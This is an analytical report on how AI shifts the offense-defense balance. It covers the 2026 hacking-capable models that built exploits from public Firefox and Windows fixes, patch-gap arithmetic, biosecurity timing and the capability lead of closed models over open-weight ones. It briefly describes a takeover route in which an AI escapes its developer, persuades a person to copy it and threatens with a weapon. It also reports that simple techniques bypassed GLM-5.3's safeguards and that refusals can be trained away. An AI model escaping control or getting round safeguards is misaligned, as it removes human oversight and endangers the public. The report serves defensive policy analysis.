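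I expect general measures like these to reduce the need for attacking skills but not remove it, because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

### Can one lost domain lose everything?

Software may be getting better for defenders while another domain gets worse for them. Barten and Martin's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates each of the main domains, though they call their ratings speculative.

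| Domain | Balance in 2025 | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Rapid detection, countermeasures made in many places |
| Computer networks | Moderately favours attack | Automated discovery and use of flaws, self-copying programs | Formal verification, automatic patching, secure hardware |
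| Information, at scale | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Mass propaganda | Automated checking, tools against manipulation |
| Information, aimed at one person | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments tailored to the target | AI advisers that notice manipulation |
| Physical security | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, rapid response, sturdier infrastructure |
| Economic niches | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to gain resources | Filling those niches first |

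Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one if an attack has to get past all of them (the "Swiss cheese" model). If three independent defences each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Barten and Martin point out that this stops working when one domain is enough for a takeover. If five domains each offer a separate route and the defender has a 95% chance of holding each one, it has only a 77% chance of holding all five. If its chance in biology is 60%, its chance of holding all five can't exceed 60%, even with perfect defences in the other four.

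Barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem", but it is true more or less by definition. It is harder to say whether any single domain is enough. They think an extremely deadly bioweapon plausibly would be. But an actor who wants to rule, not just destroy, needs working power stations and someone or something to run them afterwards. In their example of a short route to takeover, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. That takes hacking, persuasion and access to a weapon, and the defender could interrupt it at any of these steps. The single-domain argument is therefore most worrying for attacks whose only aim is damage.

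### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that the balance between attack and defence is about to shift in any of these domains. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and terrorists now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had then, but cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per head show almost no trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

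His follow-up, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds an economic reason. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner will buy any countermeasure that costs less than $10 billion. So the more a new weapon endangers, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it.

Several readers replied that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. The First World War was one of the deadliest wars, even though defence was famously strong. Death rates may mostly reflect how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. The chart also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes hundredfold swings look modest. The internet's apparent stability is a poor measure too, because people put valuable things online only after modern encryption could protect them. If encryption had stayed weak,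 there would be much less online to steal, and the share stolen might look just as small.

For a hidden project, I think the most important reply is that a weapon doesn't need to stay ahead of defences for long if a short advantage is enough to win. Many states have been conquered or wiped out, and later improvements in defence did not help them. The carrier's owner can buy a countermeasure only if there is time to build one after the danger becomes known. Tabarrok's history is good evidence that societies adapt to new weapons over years or decades, but much weaker evidence about an attack they first learn of when it happens.

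It also matters whether the attacker has anything to defend. A state that uses a new weapon has to expect others to copy it, which is one reason to look for a defence at the same time. A small group with nothing to lose, or an AI that no longer needs people to maintain its machines, might not care if others used the same weapon.

According to one essay on defensive technology, there is no single offense-defense balance to measure. Each balance is specific to a pair of opponents and their aims, and buying a defensive technology can improve one balance while worsening another. A missile shield, for example, protects the country that owns it but also weakens the threat of retaliation, so that country can attack others more safely. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly agree, since they prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance for each objective and form of conflict.

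This matters a great deal to a majority that wants to enforce a ban, because it sometimes has to attack. Software that nobody can break into helps the majority protect a power grid, but it also protects a minority actor's hidden data centre when the majority wants to look inside it or shut it down from a distance.

### Biology, the hard case

Biology has the worst rating in Barten and Martin's table, for good reasons. A pathogen copies itself, so the attacker doesn't pay for its spread, but the defender pays for each person it tests, treats or vaccinates. Even at $10 a person, vaccinating eight billion people would cost $80 billion. The defender also has to pay for monitoring in years when nobody attacks. Defenders can know exactly what is wrong within days, but they cannot send a repair to everyone's immune system overnight, so uninstalled fixes are a far worse problem than in software.

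A biological attack can be difficult even if the disease spreads easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts still see major obstacles for novices, who have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complicated procedures. A contagious disease may also harm whoever released it, which should deter most states but not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

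Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions help show what a defender would need. If each possible pathogen counts as a separate point to defend, a defender can't cover them all, because there are too many to prepare a vaccine against each. But diseases travel between people in only a few ways. Cleaner indoor air works against airborne viruses that nobody has seen before, and drugs that act on many viruses might too. A defender that concentrated on these measures could come much closer to full coverage.

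Early-warning sequencing could shorten the detection lag. Laboratories regularly read the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers, and look for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. Unlike an ordinary test, which finds only the disease it was designed for, sequencing can reveal one that nobody was looking for. It also gives vaccine developers the genetic information they need to start work.

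How much time this gains depends on how fast the disease spreads. The table below shows how many days would pass between detection and half the population having caught it. It assumes infections keep doubling at the same rate, although real epidemics slow down as people become immune or more careful.

| Share infected at detection | Infections double every 5 days | Every 10 days | Every 20 days |
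|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 days | 90 days | 179 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78 days | 156 days | 312 days |

Detecting a fast-spreading disease when a hundred times fewer people have caught it gains only 33 days. Slowing the spread so that infections double every 10 days instead of every 5 gains more than that in both rows, and the two measures together more than triple the available time. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. A vaccine that took that long would be too late in every case in the table. One that took 100 days would be ready in time in three of the six cases, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to people. Early warning therefore needs to be combined with protection that is available sooner, such as good masks, filtered air or drugs already in stock.

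AI could help with much of this work, and it could also help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, long since surpassed by newer models, outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. Studies of whether AI gives people practical help are less consistent. Earlier ones found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. Many of these studies were small, and better models soon made them out of date. Law and secrecy also limit what researchers can test and publish.

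Specialised biological tools are harder to restrain than chatbots. According to Bengio and colleagues, one survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 such tools. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone can modify them. Researchers have also used a biological model to design a substantially altered virus from scratch, though it infects only bacteria.

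The report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the overall risk, and does not conclude that attackers will win. It says better biosecurity can probably reduce biological risks at least in part, whether or not AI is involved. According to the report, AI for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the response, especially because the safeguards on current models are imperfect.

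Some of the most useful measures act before an outbreak begins. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a way to keep malicious actors from getting material they need. The majority that screens has to be close to unanimous, because even if 99 suppliers out of 100 do it, a determined buyer will look for the one that doesn't.

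## What happened in 2026 when a capable unrestrained model became freely available?

In April 2026, a group of vetted defenders got an AI model that could break into software on its own. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model with similar abilities. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of hardening software before attackers have such a model.

### A head start for defenders

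On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Exploits are programs or inputs that use a flaw in software to do something the owner never allowed. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability eventually and wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave access to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in critical software.

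Maintainers still had to write fixes for these flaws, and users had to install them. At the end of April, Chmura (2026) forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software, which could disrupt services and expose data in critical infrastructure. A programme like Glasswing can add to that danger while it reduces others, because it gives attackers more fixes to study.

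Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry malware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. Citrix Bleed, a flaw from 2023, had a public exploit after about two weeks. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

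In June, Xiao and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens this delay. They gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that this part of the browser should have kept out of reach, and failed on the repaired version. Mythos Preview produced exploits from 8 of the 18 fixes. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the median fix reached users in a Firefox release after 19 days. Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, produced two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

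The researchers repeated the test with 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The attempts cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per success. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of those computers and forces a restart only on day 11.

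Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could crash the system with 13 of those 14, and it took full control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Many organisations repair the flaws with the worst ratings first, so a rating scale based on what human researchers find difficult will sometimes lead them to repair flaws in the wrong order.

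These tests cover only exploit-writing, which is one stage of an attack. A real attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid notice. The Firefox test also used the JavaScript component outside the full browser. But writing exploits was the stage that most needed scarce experts, and Mythos Preview did it for a few thousand dollars.

### Open-weight models catch up

While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, freely available models were improving quickly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer known in China as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that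 most of the AI-made exploits found in real attacks by June were not very good.

Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain more from a model they could run privately than from a better one they couldn't get. According to Saxe, most of the criminal economy isn't limited by one difficult task such as writing exploits, so an AI agent that helps with many ordinary tasks, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, could change it a great deal.

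In July, CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 and scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the stages of building an exploit. But it built no complete exploits in American and British tests that month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, much as in Glasswing. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason to delay releasing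 weights. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the scores that accompanied the announcement, next to those of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from Anthropic.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
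| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched the closed model at finding flaws but was clearly worse at exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so this combination suits them fairly well. Z.ai also used the model for defense, and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system.

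At the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The model's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable for a small company or a criminal group with a few good servers. The release ended Z.ai's restrictions on the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

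The two-week head start was shorter than the median time for a fix to reach users in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox sample, so many of the flaws that Z.ai's partners reported on the first day could still have been unpatched when the weights were released.

### How capable and how restrained was GLM-5.3?

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis, which grouped GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview as models with a strong ability to build complete exploits on their own. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a comparison in which the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

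Anthropic's main complaint was that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors but could also help defenders.

Those percentages apply to the model as Z.ai published it. Someone who runs the weights privately can train away the refusals and avoid Z.ai's request screening, so GLM-5.3 is an unrestrained model for a determined attacker. Better refusals would mainly have stopped casual users and people who rely on a company to run the model for them.

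Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for other evidence about the model's abilities. Irregular, an AI security testing company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

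Irregular's result also shows that GLM-5.3 was far from a reliable intruder, since it never completed ten of the 13 scenarios. Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once is generous. That standard is reasonable for an attacker who can easily try again, but only if the failed attempts don't alert anyone.

### Six Firefox releases

The most concrete test came from Epoch AI in October. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources who knew only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. They asked GLM-5.3 to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if the visitor clicked nothing. This target was harder and more realistic than the single component in Anthropic's test because the exploit had to work against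 the whole browser.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. A beginner with $1,000 could not have achieved the same result from scratch. However, a criminal group would have to pay for the preparation only once, and could then use it against each new version or sell it.

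The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks might succeed with better instructions or a better open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. Still, the same model defeated another major browser on a similar budget, so the quality of the defence matters.

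Against the most recent versions of Firefox, the flaw behind a published fix wasn't enough. GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks more difficult.

The experiment is less encouraging about detection. The team used GLM-5.3 through companies that run it for customers, including Z.ai, and none of these companies refused or intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. Their attempts lasted up to two days on machines that a provider could have monitored. An attacker who ran the model on private servers would not have to get past a provider.

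### Shortening the patch gap

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them, and then distribute them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. To illustrate why, the table gives the average time an attacker would have a working exploit before the next scheduled release, assuming the developer publishes the fix at a random moment and includes it in that release.

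| Time the attacker needs | Releases every 28 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.0 days | 3.5 days | 11 hours |
| 12 hours | 13.5 days | 3.0 days | 3 hours |
| 48 hours | 12.1 days | 1.8 days | None |

With monthly releases, exposure is almost the same whether the attacker needs one hour or two days. Weekly releases reduce it by at least about three quarters. With daily releases, average exposure would be about 3 hours if the attacker needs 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attempt, and about 11 hours if the attacker needs one hour.

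The calculation favours the defender, because it assumes every user installs the release as soon as it appears. Browsers come closer to this than most software, since they download updates in the background and need only a restart. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. Factory control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on a manufacturer for updates, so their patch gap can last months whatever the release schedule.

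Keeping fixes private is also becoming less useful. Open-source projects usually work in public, and in the Windows test Mythos Preview worked out a flaw from the finished program alone. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this task, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve. Xiao and colleagues would prefer to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. That takes longer than speeding up releases, but it leaves fewer fixes for attackers to study.

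### The flaws of October

In the second half of October, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had recently played down the risks of AI hacking, but in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) he treated the wave as the moment when those risks started to materialise.

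A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. People who disclose flaws usually want them repaired, so the wave may mean that defenders are working through years-old flaws. In the flaw-finding model, this happens in the difficult middle period, when both sides find many flaws and fixes haven't reached every machine.

The period is difficult even if each fix reaches users as quickly as before. Suppose maintainers publish fixes for 25 serious flaws a month, and each fix takes 19 days to reach users. At any time, about 16 flaws are public but not yet fixed on users' systems. If AI raises the number of fixes to 100 a month, that number rises to about 63. To bring it back to 16, maintainers would have to cut the delay to less than five days while writing four times as many fixes.

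Defenders added people and money. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that security incident responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. It probably was, but strained responders are slower, and they can't all spend another month on emergency work whenever a better model comes out.

Reported hacks increased as well. At the end of the month, the exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Lambert gave this little weight, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before capable AI was available to them.

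None of this establishes that AI carried out the attacks, because a person or an AI can exploit a flaw that the other found. There is strong evidence from 2026 that AI finds flaws, but much weaker evidence that it carries out criminal attacks on its own.

| What AI did | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Found flaws | More than 10,000 in Glasswing (Fasano and colleagues), 2,436 in Z.ai's ledger (eWeek) | Real software, with defenders in charge |
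| Built exploits from published fixes | 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes (Xiao and colleagues), six of six Firefox releases (Ament and colleagues) | Experiments on real software |
| Carried out attacks with several stages | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once (AsiaOne) | Simulations |
| Caused serious harm | No serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (Blanco) | The real world |

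The last row is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. As Saxe points out, Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using AI agents in real intrusions. It could do so because they used Anthropic's own model on Anthropic's machines. Nobody has a similar record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on private servers. Investigators would have to infer the model's involvement from what the attack left behind, and an exploit written by an AI can look much like one written by a person. Attacks with unrestrained models are therefore the least likely to be counted as such in the statistics.

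### Did the world cope?

Lambert had made his original argument on 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He wrote that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. In his view, there would have been more security incidents, but they would have accelerated an existing trend rather than created a new kind of disaster.

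Lambert was answering dramatic warnings. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to careless actors. Lambert thought people who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction that these models would cripple essential computer systems and cause harm on a scale not seen before AI. He thought the prediction was on course to fail.

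By 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He noted that he was not a security expert and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change coming to how the industry works with software. He now gave more credit to people who had described the danger in more measured terms, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted chaos if attackers got exploits for nearly all software. Lambert thought the chaos had so far reached only those who run large digital products, though he accepted that this could change.

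He also pointed out that Epoch's Firefox exploit was only one step towards real harm, since an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. This is true, and it helps explain why serious harm need not follow within a month of an alarming experiment. But those extra steps are not much of an obstacle for organised criminals, who have been luring people to malicious websites for decades.

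Anthropic's September warning was about what attackers had become able to do, while Lambert's reply was about what they had visibly done, so both can be right. There had been very little time to settle the matter. Lambert's first post came less than six weeks after the weights were released, and his second about nine weeks after. For comparison, WannaCry, which people wrote without help from such a model, appeared more than eight weeks after a fix made public the flaw it exploited.

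Lambert's case is strongest against the claim that one capable open-weight model would quickly bring down essential services. If that had been likely, some of the many people who downloaded GLM-5.3 would probably have done so by the end of October. The lack of a catastrophe is informative because so many people had the model, and small attackers with different aims and little patience tend to use the tools they have.

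We can infer much less about a single patient actor from several quiet months. A state or well-funded group that finds a valuable flaw has good reason to keep it secret until it matters most, because using the flaw would lead to its repair. We would therefore expect quiet months whether no such actor existed or one was still preparing.

Software is also unusually easy to repair. Mozilla fixed the flaw Epoch had reported and sent the fix to Firefox's roughly 200 million users in a routine release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That advice is sensible for hacking but would not help against a pathogen or a space probe.

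### A network with nobody defending it

The AI models that were best at hacking in 2026 were closed, not open-weight. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested them in its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research and compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

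In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network. Models went from beating that network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months. An attacker could pay for nearly 600 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the price of Epoch's work on Firefox.

However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders to check alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords while the models worked. The result shows that these models can defeat a hardened network if nobody intervenes. A good security team, or restrained AI agents monitoring the network around the clock, might notice the intrusion early enough to stop it, but the test could not measure how often.

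OpenAI can still monitor customers who use either model and cut off those who misuse it. That protection lasts until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, so before then defenders have to find and fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit.

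## How large a capability lead does the defence need?

The defenders' head start has to be longer than the time they take to use it. Suppose they get a model with a new ability *C* months before any attacker does. They need *F* months to find the weaknesses it exposes, *R* months to repair them and *U* months to get the repairs into use everywhere. The lead protects them only if

*F* + *R* + *U* < *C*

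By this test, how early the defenders get a model matters more than how much better it is. *C* begins when the maintainers of vulnerable systems can use the model. If a developer keeps a new model to itself for three months and an open-weight equivalent appears after six, the maintainers have only three months. *U* runs until the last important system has the fix, so a short average time to install it isn't enough.

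In recent measurements, the lead over open-weight models was roughly four to seven months, at least in hacking. Some kinds of repair can be done in that time, but others take far longer.

### Weeks: a web browser

Firefox is one of the easiest products to repair quickly. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025, and sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and patched 271 flaws the model found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

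If a search takes two weeks, a repair takes another two and the fix takes 19 days to reach users, the cycle takes just under seven weeks, which is less than half of a four-month lead.

GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox about five months after Mozilla got the stronger model. Its attacks relied on the patch gap, the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users, which exists however long the lead is. But the latest attacks also needed an unpublished flaw that Mozilla's searches had missed or newer code had introduced.

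So a lead has to be long enough for many searches. Suppose each two-week search finds a fifth of the remaining flaws, and programmers add no new ones. Repair and delivery take about five weeks, so the defender has to find a flaw at least five weeks before the lead ends for the fix to arrive in time. A six-month lead leaves time for ten searches, after which about 11% of the flaws remain, while a four-month lead leaves time for only six, after which about 26% remain.

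### Years: encryption

Replacing the world's encryption takes much longer. Web browsers, banks and car keys rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two devices communicate securely without first sharing a secret. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most versions in use. The American standards agency NIST spent ten years choosing replacements that should withstand one.

*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June 2026 memorandum from the White House budget director (Vought, 2026), sets deadlines for federal agencies. They are to list their systems and plan the work by 2027, run pilots until 2028 and convert the encryption of their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030. Digital signatures on those systems follow in 2031 and everything else by 2035. Agencies have to replace or switch off old equipment that can't run the new methods. They had 120 days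 just to submit a plan, which is about as long as the shortest measured capability lead.

Installation alone takes nine years, so a six-month lead makes almost no difference. Even finishing on time would not protect messages that someone copied before then and stored to decrypt later. If information must stay secret for ten years, the defence needs a lead equal to the migration time plus ten years.

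This problem became more pressing in December 2026. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the American government about discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, so outsiders can't tell how far the planned migration would help. The NCSC still advised organisations to act urgently on the migration.

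If open-weight models could make the same discovery four to seven months later, attackers would have it between April and July 2027, when most federal agencies would still be listing their systems. Keeping the details secret may give defenders more time, because attackers would have to find the weakness themselves, but nobody knows how much.

Defenders can also reduce *U* in advance. Vought's memorandum requires "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that administrators can change the encryption method in a settings file without rewriting the program. This could cut the next migration from years to months, though it would not speed up the current one much.

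### Measuring the lead

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of the gap between open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest needed some general technical knowledge, while the hardest eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

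The other main test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The network also had no active defenders.

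The open-weight models were much cheaper than the Claude models. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

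AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It also warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump within five months.

Epoch AI's comparison, which Barry describes, combines several hacking tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Epoch therefore put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, though it cautions that some scores are based on only a few tests.

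AISI and Epoch measured the lead differently, so Epoch's result does not mean that it had grown since AISI's tests. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been available for over six weeks. Counting back from the release of its weights at the end of August would give a lead of about four to six months. The lead grows while the best open-weight model ages and shrinks when a new one comes out. Defenders should plan for the shorter figure, because their time to prepare ends on the day the new model is released.

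Measurements outside hacking are fairly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, separating those with published questions from those with private ones.

| Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
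| Hacking, models from the first half of 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

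The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones flatter open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train for tests they can see.

Biology is the most worrying exception. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. This is one test, and the leading models all scored close to the estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to show differences between them. But the result gives little reason to expect a long lead in biology, where defences such as vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation take longest to prepare.

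All these figures compare models that researchers could obtain. A minority actor that stole the weights of a closed model could have no lag. The figures also would not apply to a state that had secretly trained its own model.

### The lead as preparation time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) shares the underlying idea. It recommends reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

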